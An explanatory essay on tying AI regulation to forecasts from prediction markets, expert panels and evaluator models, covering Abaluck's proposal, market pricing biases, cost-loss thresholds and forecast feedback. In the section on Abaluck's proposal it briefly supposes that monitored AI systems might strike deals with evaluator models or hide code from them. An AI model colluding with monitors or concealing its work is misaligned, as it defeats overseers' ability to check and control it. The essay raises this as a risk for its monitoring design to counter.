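# Tying AI Regulation to Forecasts from Prediction Markets and Expert Panels

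## What a forecast trigger is and who has proposed one for AI

A forecast trigger is a rule that starts or ends a legal duty when a forecast crosses a threshold set in advance. For AI, a legislature could write a duty into law now, such as a pause on training more powerful models or an outside audit before release, and leave the start date open. The duty would bind AI developers once an agreed forecast, such as the probability of a mass-casualty biological attack with AI help in the next year, rose above the threshold. The forecast would aggregate the estimates of many people or many computer models into a single probability or other number.

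Such a rule lets lawmakers debate what to do separately from when to do it. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous, or whether it will at all, may still agree on what should happen if the danger looks close. Many rules make the same separation without forecasting by using an indicator trigger, which starts a duty when something already measured, such as the computing power used to train a model or the number of cases of a disease, crosses a set value. The triggers in today's AI rules are indicator triggers, and so are nearly all those proposed.

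### The triggers that AI rules use today

The most established indicator is training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that a model can also fall into this category if evaluations show it has high-impact capabilities. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump rescinded the order.

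Regulators like compute because they can know it before training begins. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it a very imperfect proxy for risk, since compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is itself only a rough guide to the harm that will follow. They would use it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. California's governor objected more bluntly when he vetoed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill, in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations at all, or on a system's actual risks. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing regime bases a duty on the compute that a model uses after training, when it answers questions and carries out tasks. The Carnegie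 Endowment (2025) has suggested applying the threshold to companies instead of models, so that duties would start once a company spends a certain amount per year on AI research or compute.

If-then commitments tie the trigger more closely to the danger. Holden Karnofsky described them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, a developer needs to have specified safeguards ready only once its model can do a specified dangerous thing. In December, Karnofsky (2024) published a paper on "tripwire capabilities", the abilities that should trigger a commitment. In the standard example, given by the newsletter Transformer, tests show that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on making biological weapons. The developer may then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and must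 store it securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

Companies have mostly made these commitments voluntarily, so they can revise them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to pair capability levels with required safeguards and, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, included a commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February. Firstpost quoted the company's statement that it would no longer keep the commitment to pause, a decision it attributed to heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. The employee who led the rewrite conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people would be upset to see the company stop "binding ourselves to the mast", but noted that Anthropic had always been free to change the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in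 effect since July, is built around a safety roadmap and published risk reports. A company would not be free to change a trigger written into law, whether the trigger used an indicator or a forecast.

### How many opinions become one number

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain laboratory releases a certain model by December, and it trades at 30 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects to make 10 cents by buying, which pushes the price up, while one who thinks it is 20% sells, which pushes it down. Observers treat the price at which buying and selling balance as the event's probability, here about 30%. *How Markets Price Reality*, a university report, lists elections, armed conflicts, court rulings and economic indicators among the things people now trade on this way.

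A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event. Some traders buy contracts as insurance and will pay more than the odds justify, and small investors sometimes buy a contract because others are buying it. Long horizons also distort prices, because someone who ties up money for five years wants at least the interest that a safe bond would have paid. At 4% a year, even a contract certain to pay $1 in five years would sell for about 82 cents, unless the exchange pays interest on deposits.

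Markets can also produce a conditional forecast, which estimates an outcome on the assumption that something else happens. The exchange cancels all trades if the assumption turns out false. The economist Robin Hanson based futarchy, his theory of government, on such forecasts. In *Futarchy Details* he describes two markets that estimate an agreed measure of success, one assuming that a proposal passes and the other that it fails. The organisation adopts the proposal if the first estimate is higher. Hanson reports that MetaDAO, an online organisation, had used this method for key decisions for about a year. Futarchy is an older idea than the forecast trigger and a more ambitious one, since it uses market prices to choose a policy rather than only to start one that legislators have already chosen.

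An expert panel is a fixed group of specialists or skilled forecasters whose estimates an organiser collects and combines, usually by taking the median, the middle value when the answers are ranked. One extreme answer barely moves the median. A panellist already above it can go from 5% to 90% without changing the result. Who sits on the panel matters much more. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on existential risks with several groups of forecasters, including AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A trigger set at 1% would have fired if it used the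 experts' median, but not if it used the superforecasters'.

An evaluator model is an AI system used to forecast the risks of AI development. Its operator gives it a precisely worded question and relevant documents, and asks for a probability. Several different models can answer separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers. This approach is attractive because a model can answer thousands of questions every day, including obscure ones that would not attract enough traders for a market to price.

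All these methods yield probabilities, and forecasters have two standard ways of checking probabilities against events. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so that of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30%, about 30% occur. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that did not counts as 0. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to something that happens and 30% to something that doesn't:

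(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
Brier score = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Forecasts can't be checked until somebody rules on whether the event happened, using criteria fixed beforehand. This ruling is called the resolution.

### Abaluck's proposal

The most developed plan for a forecast trigger in AI is *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, a short note by the economist Jason Abaluck (2026). Abaluck worries that the capabilities measured under if-then commitments may be poor guides to danger, or may show up only after a dangerous change in something nobody was measuring. He wants the regulator to act on the probability of a bad event instead.

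A government agency, or an outside body under contract to one, would build a set of evaluator models on top of leading AI systems. These models would have read-only access to every frontier lab's code, training runs and research notes. They would run in sealed computing environments with no outgoing network connection, because labs would reasonably fear a rival's model reading their code. The only outputs would be the forecast probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. The scheme would still use an indicator trigger, since only labs above some compute or capability threshold would have to keep auditable records, open them to the evaluators and obtain authorisation for the riskier training runs and releases.

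Each evaluator would then forecast, independently of the others, the probability of specific dangerous events over the next one, three, six and twelve months. These events include a biological disaster and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The forecasts are conditional on the lab's current and planned research going ahead. Otherwise an evaluator would have to guess what the regulator would do, and a low probability might mean only that the evaluator expected a pause.

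Abaluck wants every question to be as exact as a contract on a commercial prediction market, and he lists five things each one must specify. His worked example concerns a hypothetical future OpenAI model.

| What the question must fix | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| The condition | OpenAI gives the public general access to GPT-7 through its programming interface before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
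| The outcome and its severity | An AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least 1 million people |
| The time limit | By June 1, 2029 |
| The place and population | Anywhere in the world; human deaths |
| The model's causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

This condition covers only a release without the extra safeguards, so a regulator deciding whether to permit a release with them would need a forecast on a separate question.

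When the forecast risk gets too high, Abaluck thinks the natural response is to pause further frontier development for an extensive safety audit. Work resumes once the forecast probability of disaster, assuming work resumes, has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. Few pause proposals have such a definite rule for ending the pause, and this one gives a paused lab a reason to fix whatever raised the forecast risk.

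Abaluck accepts that proven superforecasters still beat the best models when both have similar information, so he would supplement the evaluators with less frequent superforecaster predictions as a check until the models have matched them. The models would also have to pass tests before anyone relied on them. One is whether they can use inside information to beat public forecasts of release dates or of unreleased models' benchmark scores. Another is whether they can predict how much an AI system will speed up the training of other models, or how well it will troubleshoot virology experiments. Unlike catastrophes, such events happen often enough to produce a track record.

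He considers how labs and AI systems might cheat. Labs might hide material, so he proposes audits, heavy civil penalties, loss of the authorisation to train or deploy, and criminal liability. The AI systems under observation might strike deals with the evaluators, so he would use evaluator models of different origins and keep their identities secret from the labs. He also thinks a frontier model could hide code from an evaluator. He doubts that anyone can fully prevent this and asks the evaluators to allow for it in their forecasts.

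The note does not set a threshold. Abaluck says that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would call for immediate action, and that a far smaller existential risk might justify a shutdown, but he leaves the choice of threshold to separate analysis. He asks for a fixed rule to merge several risks into one figure and suggests that it might use the largest of them. Five independent dangers at 2% each would then be reported as 2%, although the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 10%. He does not say how to combine evaluators that disagree, or what happens with labs outside the regulator's jurisdiction. He concedes that a conditional forecast can show that some action is needed without showing which action would help.

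### Funded markets on AI's effects

Abaluck would have his evaluators use prediction-market prices, and he cites a proposal by three other economists. In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) want AI labs, large technology companies and philanthropists to fund markets on AI's economic effects. The contracts would cover employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, and would pay out based on official US labour statistics. Other contracts would cover AI capabilities.

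Such markets barely exist, they argue, because each trader waits for the others. When few people trade, prices are noisy and nobody can buy or sell much without moving them, which keeps people away. A sponsor can get trading started by paying traders to post standing offers. The people who set the price still risk their own money, unlike the economists whom the Forecasting Research Institute paid to answer a survey on the same subject. The three don't know how much sponsorship would be enough. They also dismiss the existing contests on the forecasting site Metaculus as having few participants and small rewards. A Metaculus employee replied under the essay that the site's tournament on labour automation has a $35,000 prize pool.

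For anyone designing a trigger, the most useful part is an appendix with four tests of a good contract:

- Verifiability: anyone can check the result. "Will AI have caused Cheerios sales to double?" fails, because nobody can observe the sales that would have occurred without AI.
- Stability: the same body will keep publishing the same figure, measured in the same way, until the contract ends. Figures that one company discloses voluntarily fail.
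- Robustness to gaming: the quantity is too large for a trader to shift. A few million dollars might distort the sales of one product, but not national employment in a major occupation.
- Attention: enough people care about the question to trade on it.

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh want students, firms and governments to have better information. Their essay does not propose a trigger, because it attaches no legal duty to any market price, but it exposes a difficulty in Abaluck's proposal. The fifth part of his example question is whether access to GPT-7 contributed substantially to an attack. No statistical office publishes an answer to that, so somebody would have to investigate and rule, perhaps years later and with a great deal of money or blame at stake. Dropping the causal part would make the question easier to resolve, but it would then count attacks in which the model played no role.

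### Few other proposals

Hardly anyone else has proposed tying AI duties to forecasts. The closest idea in the scholarly literature is Koessler and colleagues' risk threshold, a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. A law that imposed a duty whenever an aggregated estimate passed that limit would be a forecast trigger. Koessler and colleagues instead argue that risk thresholds should help companies and regulators decide where to set capability thresholds, and may inform decisions about particular models. They think risk thresholds should not be the sole basis of a strict rule until risk estimates become more reliable. One of their reasons is that a company facing a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. Abaluck's use of outside evaluators addresses that incentive but does not otherwise make the estimates more reliable.

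Specialists were similarly cautious in late 2024, when Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The average rating was 1.22 for the statement that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions, and 0.00 for the statement that crossing one should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) adds that no major regulatory framework has yet defined an acceptable level of AI risk in measurable terms, so a forecast trigger could not take its number from existing law.

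Abaluck takes the idea of a speed limit from economic theory. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator facing a firm that may know more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. Both learn about a technology by scaling it up, which they cannot undo, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The best policy for the worst case is a cap on how far the firm may scale in each period, adjusted as the regulator learns. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to carry out later. The theory takes the regulator's information as given, and forecasts are one way of supplying it. However, the cap in the model moves by degrees, and Abaluck's on-off pause is the special case in which it allows no growth.

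Other recent plans are also automatic, and they use measurements. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) borrows from bank regulation, where riskier lending obliges a bank to hold more capital. He multiplies a model's training compute by scores for its autonomy and reach, and controls become stricter as the product rises. Even the part he calls "forward-looking" responds to a capability test that a model has already taken. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed that the US government prepare thresholds for automated AI research. Beyond those thresholds, companies would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. IFP was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the means to pace such research. The international version, in *Proposing the Conditional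 AI Safety Treaty*, builds on commitments that take effect once testers find "red-line" capabilities.

### The main argument on each side

The case for forecasts is that they can trigger regulation before a capability test would. A capability test measures what a model can already do, so by then the lab has built the model and may be using it internally. Transformer feared that legislation might take another 24 months after a model crossed a tripwire, but any trigger written into law in advance would remove that delay, whether it used tests or forecasts. Forecasts can also account for things that no capability test covers, such as how many people want to misuse a model and how well hospitals and governments have prepared. Koessler and colleagues count both among the factors that separate a capable model from a harmful one.

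The main objection to forecast triggers is that they replace a measurement with an opinion. An auditor can recount training compute or rerun a test but has no comparable way to check an estimated 4% chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability deserves trust when it rests on a record of similar past events or on a well-founded theory, as with asteroid impacts, and that estimates of extinction risk from AI have neither. They see this as a problem of legitimacy as well as accuracy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and a forecast alone is a weak reason.

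They don't think a good track record on other questions shows that a forecaster can be trusted on rare disasters, because scoring rules barely penalize mistakes about rare events. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance takes a Brier penalty of 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.01% takes almost none. They calculate that reliably telling a perfect forecaster from one who never goes below 1% would take on the order of a trillion forecasts if the two answered different questions, and about 80,000 if they answered the same ones. Even the smaller number is far more than a forecaster of AI disasters could accumulate.

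Abaluck would have to base his reply on his frequent test events, the release dates and benchmark scores that let evaluators build a track record within months. The dispute is therefore largely about whether skill at forecasting those events carries over to disasters that have never happened. *Where would good forecasts most help AI governance efforts*, written by a forecaster, is sympathetic to forecasting but doubts that superforecasters' skill extends to the AI questions that matter most for action. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to narrow this gap by starting from the larger risk and looking for the questions whose answers would be most informative about it. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions.

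## How likely a harm must be before a duty should start

Weather forecasters have long had a standard method for choosing the kind of threshold that Abaluck leaves open. They compare the cost of a precaution with the damage it should prevent. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces this "cost-loss" model to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. The same arithmetic works for AI duties, but the inputs are much harder to find.

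### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a duty costs C per year, the harm would cost L, and the duty removes a share e of the risk. If the probability of the harm within the year is p without the duty, society can expect to lose:

Without the duty: pL
With the duty: C + (1 − e)pL

The duty is worth its cost when C + (1 − e)pL is less than pL, which simplifies to p > C/(eL). If the duty costs $2 billion, the harm would be $1 trillion and the duty removes half the risk, the threshold is 2/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.4%. At that probability, the duty prevents an average of $2 billion of harm a year, equal to its cost. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, reach the same rule by dividing the loss into a part that precautions can prevent, which is eL here, and a part that they can't.

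| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| The duty costs $20 billion | 4% |
| The harm costs $100 billion | 4% |
| The harm costs $10 trillion | 0.04% |
| The duty removes 10% of the risk | 2% |
| The duty removes all of the risk | 0.2% |

A pause that only postpones a dangerous release, or moves the work to a country without the rule, removes very little risk, so its e is small. If e is 0.01, the threshold in the example rises to 20%. If C is larger than eL, the threshold exceeds 100% and no forecast can justify the duty.

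### A ladder of duties

Reporting and audits are cheap, so they should have low thresholds even if they remove only a little risk. A pause costs far more, so it needs a higher threshold. The figures below are invented and still assume a harm of $1 trillion. Each row shows what a duty adds to those above it.

| Duty | Added cost per year | Added share of risk removed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
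| Reporting | $20 million | 5% | 0.04% |
| Outside audits | $600 million | 15% | 0.4% |
| Pause | $30 billion | 30% | 10% |

A single trigger for all three duties would have a threshold of about 6%. At a forecast of 2%, no duty would start, although reporting and audits would together prevent $4 billion of expected harm for $620 million. At 8%, the pause would start too, costing $30 billion to prevent $24 billion of expected harm. Giving each duty its own trigger avoids both errors. Reporting and audits also give forecasters better evidence, and including that benefit in the table would further lower the thresholds for both duties.

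The duty with the lowest threshold may not need a trigger. Zhu and colleagues found that weather forecasts were most valuable to users whose threshold was close to the usual frequency of the event. If the everyday risk is already well above a duty's threshold, the legislature should impose the duty now. A forecast trigger is useful mainly for duties that are too expensive to impose today but might soon be worth their cost.

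### How hard it is to check a small probability

On this ladder, forecasters would have to distinguish a risk of 1 in 2,500 from one of 1 in 250, but their estimates of extreme AI risks can differ by much more. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a forecasting study in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of estimates of these risks differed by a factor of about 100. If those percentiles were 0.04% and 4%, the lower would barely start the reporting duty and the higher would be ten times the threshold for audits.

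The rule also depends on calibration. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) gives C/L as the best threshold only for a perfectly calibrated forecast, and does not use that ratio directly as an operating threshold. Weather services can correct their forecasts from experience. Zhu and colleagues explain that if an event happens 40% of the time when half of a set of computer forecasts predict it, the service can issue a probability of 40% instead of 50%. Even so, their set of 14 forecasts was too small to serve users with very low thresholds, who did slightly worse by following it than by relying on long-run averages.

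Nobody can correct forecasts of AI disasters this way, because there is no record of such disasters. Suppose a regulator wants to check a forecast that the risk is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no disaster in n independent questions would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches about 300. So the regulator needs about 300 comparable questions without a disaster to rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.4% takes about 750, and 0.04% takes about 7,500. One question per quarter about each of five labs would yield 20 a year, so even 300 would take 15 years. By then the early questions would concern obsolete systems, and labs that use similar methods don't provide independent tests.

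A regulator could instead forecast a more likely event that must come before the disaster. Suppose a disaster would require a particular AI capability, and once a lab had that capability, the disaster would have a 2% chance of following within the year. A 0.4% threshold for the disaster then becomes a 20% threshold for the capability. Forecasters can build a track record much faster on events with a 20% chance, but the 2% is still a guess.

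### Why market prices exaggerate rare and distant risks

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI disaster happens within ten years. It sells for 20 cents, but a trader thinks the true chance is 0.4%. To bet against the disaster, the trader would have to pay 80 cents for the opposite contract and wait ten years to receive $1. The same 80 cents would grow to $1.18 over that time in a bond at 4% a year, so the trader buys the bond instead and the contract's price stays at 20 cents.

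Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive the range of prices at which a trader stays out. Let b be what a dollar would grow to elsewhere by the end of the contract, here 1.04¹⁰ = 1.48, and q the trader's own probability:

Buy if the price is below q/b = 0.004/1.48, or 0.3 cents
Bet against if it is above 1 − (1 − q)/b = 1 − 0.996/1.48, or 33 cents

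Even if every trader put the risk at 0.4%, none would have a reason to correct a price of 30 cents. Page and Clemen studied more than 500,000 transactions across 1,787 markets and found the bias that this model predicts. Prices were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, and the bias was worse for events further in the future. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports the same pattern at long horizons on today's two largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket.

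Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, note that for months Polymarket traders could bet at about 96 cents that Jesus Christ would not return in 2025. Read as a probability, that price implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming, ten times the threshold for audits in the ladder above. They estimate that traders wanted a return of roughly 3% to 7% a year for locking up their money. Correcting for this removed between 48% and 88% of the tendency for mispricing to grow with time among near-certain contracts.

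Paying interest on open positions helps, and both exchanges now do so to some extent. Because few long contracts have ended since then, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) simulated markets with language models as traders. Lengthening the horizon from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, far less than earlier studies had found, and interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. This is encouraging for a 10% threshold but less so for a 0.4% threshold, which is smaller than the bias. The simulation also stopped at two years. On a ten-year contract paying 4% interest, a trader who expects 7% from stocks would still not bet against a 0.4% risk until the price passed about 25 cents.

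Fees and thin trading add to the problem. A trader who thinks a 1-cent contract is worth 0.4 cents expects to gain only 0.6 cents by correcting the price, so a fee of that size removes the incentive. Traders also have little interest in obscure questions. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* finds that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% of Polymarket's volume. Even where trading is active, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, show that low-priced contracts on Kalshi win too rarely for buyers to break even. In a later version of the study, Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce this pattern by assuming that traders disagree modestly and tend to overstate small probabilities slightly. Nobody would be left to collect on a contract that pays out if humans go extinct, and no exchange can fix that.

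Most of these distortions push small probabilities up, so a low threshold based on market prices would tend to produce false alarms. Prices are much more usable when the threshold is high and the date is near. In a one-year contract at 4% interest, a trader who puts the risk at 10% will buy below 9.6 cents and bet against the event above 13.5 cents, so the price can be off by much less.

### False alarms, missed alarms and flicker

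Even when the forecast probabilities are accurate, the cost-loss rule produces mostly false alarms. If the duty in the original example starts whenever the risk is 0.4%, no disaster follows in 249 cases out of 250. Those 250 alarms cost $500 billion and prevent, on average, half of a $1 trillion disaster, so the costs equal the benefits. The threshold is so low because a missed alarm costs 249 times as much as a false one. But the public would see the cost of every alarm and would rarely see a disaster.

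Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd. When he cries wolf, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should therefore cry wolf when the probability of a wolf reaches 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms may be false. But the villagers stop coming after false alarms. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability at which forecasters issue it. Under that assumption, the best threshold for a very cheap precaution rises from near zero to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's severe weather service used for early warnings.

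AI developers can't ignore a legal duty after repeated false alarms the way people can ignore a warning, but a legislature that tires of false alarms can repeal the duty. This risk is a reason to set the threshold for a pause somewhat above C/(eL). It is unclear how far above, since Roulston and Smith say that the link between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood even for weather warnings.

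If a forecast hovers around the threshold, the duty could start and stop every few days. Averaging the forecast over time prevents much of this. If a forecast normally at 5% jumps to 80% for one day, its 30-day average reaches only 7.5%, which is still below a 10% threshold. The law can also require the average to stay above the threshold for a minimum period before the duty starts, and set a lower threshold for ending it. For example, a pause that starts at 10% might end only when the forecast falls below 6%.

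These devices all reduce false alarms but make it more likely that a real danger is missed. If the forecast rises from 5% to 20% and stays there, the 30-day average takes ten days to reach 10%, and a two-week minimum period delays the pause until day 24. That may be too slow for a fast-moving danger, so the rule could include a much higher threshold that starts the pause at once. Light duties such as reporting hardly need these devices, because a few unnecessary weeks of reporting do little harm.

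### Caps that adjust as the regulator learns

The cost-loss rule treats each year's decision separately. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits*, the regulator weighs all future periods together, which leads to their adjustable cap on scaling. The technology in their model is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. Scaling it up increases the resulting gain or loss to society. The firm has a stronger incentive to scale up than society does, because the firm captures an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm. The regulator can use any scheme of taxes or limits.

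The regulator sets the cap at the pace at which it would scale the technology if it controlled the lab and had only its own information. The firm can scale up to that pace untaxed but is prohibited from going faster. No scheme can guarantee a better outcome, since the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The cap also never does worse than direct control on average. A firm that is keener to scale than society is will go slower than the cap only if it has bad news or sees value in waiting for more news, and society also benefits from the delay in those cases.

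Their 2024 paper shows how a softer tool, a flat tax on development, can fail. A firm may grow more confident with each step that brings no disaster and keep developing, with no limit on society's losses. When the regulator also learns, it should adjust the cap only as its own beliefs change.

This result is good theoretical support for making limits respond to forecasts, if an aggregated forecast is the regulator's best estimate of the danger. It does not show that such a forecast would be reliable. The regulator in the model draws correct conclusions from its evidence, which critics of AI forecasting doubt can be done, and does not have to consider whether its own rule will change the forecasts. The model also has only one firm and no foreign rivals. Because the cap comes from weighing all future periods, the result does not identify a single probability at which development should stop.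 Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them, and say that we may still be "some distance from warranting any policy action".

### When the inputs are guesses

A council that salts its roads knows roughly what salt and accidents cost, but for an AI catastrophe, C, L and e are all guesses, and their errors multiply. Suppose a duty costs between $1 billion and $10 billion, the harm would cost between $100 billion and $10 trillion, and the duty removes between 10% and 50% of the risk. The threshold could then be from 0.02% to 100%.

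This problem is worse for extinction. If each of eight billion lives counts as $10 million, the pause in the ladder is worth its cost once the risk of extinction reaches about 1 in 800,000. Almost any forecast would start the pause, and anyone who disliked that result could choose a smaller L. Zhu and colleagues warned that a dollar figure can't capture some losses, such as loss of life. Even for weather, which has long records, *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* finds that a forecast's value is highly sensitive to assumptions about how losses compound.

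The best reply is that legislators make these guesses even when they don't write them down. A compute threshold, a capability test and a decision to do nothing all imply some view of how much a harm matters. The formula at least lets people work backwards from a proposal to that view. If a pause would cost $30 billion and remove 30% of the risk, starting it when the forecast probability of the harm reaches 10% implies a harm of about $1 trillion. For a legislator who fears extinction, that threshold is far too high. For one who expects nothing worse than a $100 billion cyberattack, the pause would never be worth its cost.

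This reply is strongest for duties that cost little. Even if the harm were only $100 billion, the threshold for the reporting duty in the ladder would still be only 0.4%, so people with very different values of L could agree to it. For a pause, working backwards shows what legislators disagree about but can't settle the disagreement, so they would have to make a political choice about the threshold.

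## How a forecast changes once a rule depends on it

The cost-loss rule is based on the probability of harm without the duty. A market price does not measure this, because traders profit from predicting what actually happens, which depends partly on whether the duty starts. Once a law ties the duty to the price, traders have to predict whether the law will trigger the duty as well as whether the harm will occur. This feedback problem arises even if every trader is honest and well informed.

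### When no price is consistent

Suppose a duty starts when a market puts the risk of some harm at 10% or more. The risk is 20% without the duty and 4% with it, and all the traders know this. They trade a contract that pays $1 if the harm occurs. If they expect the duty, they price the contract at 4 cents. That is below the threshold, so the duty doesn't start, the risk is 20%, and the price is too low. If they expect no duty, they price the contract at 20 cents, which starts the duty and cuts the risk to 4%, so the price is too high.

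Not every pair of risks causes this trouble:

| Risk without the duty | Risk with the duty | Consistent price |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Below the threshold | The risk without the duty; it stays off |
| At or above it | At or above it | The risk with the duty; it starts |
| At or above it | Below it | None |
| Below it | At or above it | Both |

The last row describes a duty that increases the risk, perhaps by driving work to a less careful lab. If the risk is 8% without the duty and 12% with it, and the duty applies at a price of 12 cents but not at 8 cents, then either price would be accurate. Whether the duty applies would then depend only on what traders expect.

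For a duty that removes a share e of the risk, there is no consistent price when the risk without it is at least the threshold t but less than t/(1 − e). With a threshold of 10%, the gap looks like this:

| Share of risk removed | Risks with no consistent price |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% to 10.5% |
| 30% | 10% to 14.3% |
| 80% | 10% to 50% |
| 100% | 10% and above |

A reporting duty would rarely fall into the gap, but a very effective duty often would.

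A consistent price does exist if the regulator can act at random when the price is exactly 10 cents. If a is the chance that it acts, the price has to equal the average risk:

4a + 20(1 − a) = 10, so a = 10/16 = 62.5%

If the risk is 20% without the duty and 4% with it, traders who expect a 62.5% chance of the duty will correctly price the contract at 10 cents. But the regulator would have to know both risks to find the right odds of imposing the duty. If the risks were 12% and 2.4%, the price would again be 10 cents, but the odds would have to be about 21%. A regulator who sees only the price can't tell these cases apart, and one who already knows the risks doesn't need the market. In the first case, the public would also be left with a 10% risk when imposing the duty for certain could have cut it to 4%.

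### Inflation forecasts that stop being informative

Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found this problem in a proposal for central banks. A bank could adjust its policy until private forecasts of inflation, either from professional forecasters or implied by asset prices, matched its target. Suppose the target is 2% and everyone trusts the bank to hit it. Forecasters then predict 2% whatever has happened to the economy, because they expect the bank to offset it. The bank sees a forecast of 2% and can't tell what it needs to offset.

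In Bernanke and Woodford's model, strict targeting of private forecasts typically has no rational expectations equilibrium, in which forecasters correctly anticipate the policy and the central bank does what its rule requires. Policies close to strict targeting are likely to work badly too, and looser forecast-based rules are prone to having many equilibria. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy. As a Federal Reserve governor, Bernanke (2004) said in *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices* that a strategy of meeting the market's expectations of policy "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors".

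An AI regulator that promised to keep the forecast risk below 1% could end up in the same position. If forecasters believed the promise, they would answer "below 1%" whatever the labs were doing.

### When a regulator can learn from a price

The general model comes from Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*. It has a firm, a market in one of the firm's securities, and somebody who may intervene to help the firm, such as a bank regulator. Its main assumptions are:

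- Traders know the firm's underlying health, meaning its expected cash flow without intervention. The regulator does not.
- Intervention raises the cash flow, helps weak firms at least as much as strong ones, and has a fixed cost for the regulator. A fully informed regulator would intervene only when the firm's health was below some cutoff.
- The regulator sees the security's price and also has its own rough estimate of the firm's health, with a known maximum error.
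- The price equals the security's expected value, allowing for the chance of intervention.

Suppose a regulator helps firms whose cash flow would otherwise be below 100, its help adds 20, and a firm's security is worth the same as its cash flow. A firm at 110 gets no help and trades at 110, while a firm at 90 gets help and also trades at 110. The regulator can't tell them apart from the price alone, but it can if its own estimate of the original cash flow is always off by less than 10. An estimate of 97 would then rule out 110. If the error could be as large as 15, an estimate of 97 would fit both firms.

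In general, the regulator can follow its preferred policy only if the maximum error in its information is less than half the improvement from intervening at the cutoff. Near that limit, other equilibria can appear in which the regulator intervenes too much if it watches share prices, or too little if it watches debt prices. With much worse information, no equilibrium exists. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers refuse to quote prices because they would lose money.

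The regulator therefore needs decent information of its own before it can use the market's. In an earlier version about banks, *Market-Based Regulation and the Informational Content of Prices* (2006), the same economists, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, advised regulators to keep examining banks directly. Market prices had looked like a cheap substitute for supervising US banks and similar institutions, which cost federal and state governments nearly $3 billion in 2005.

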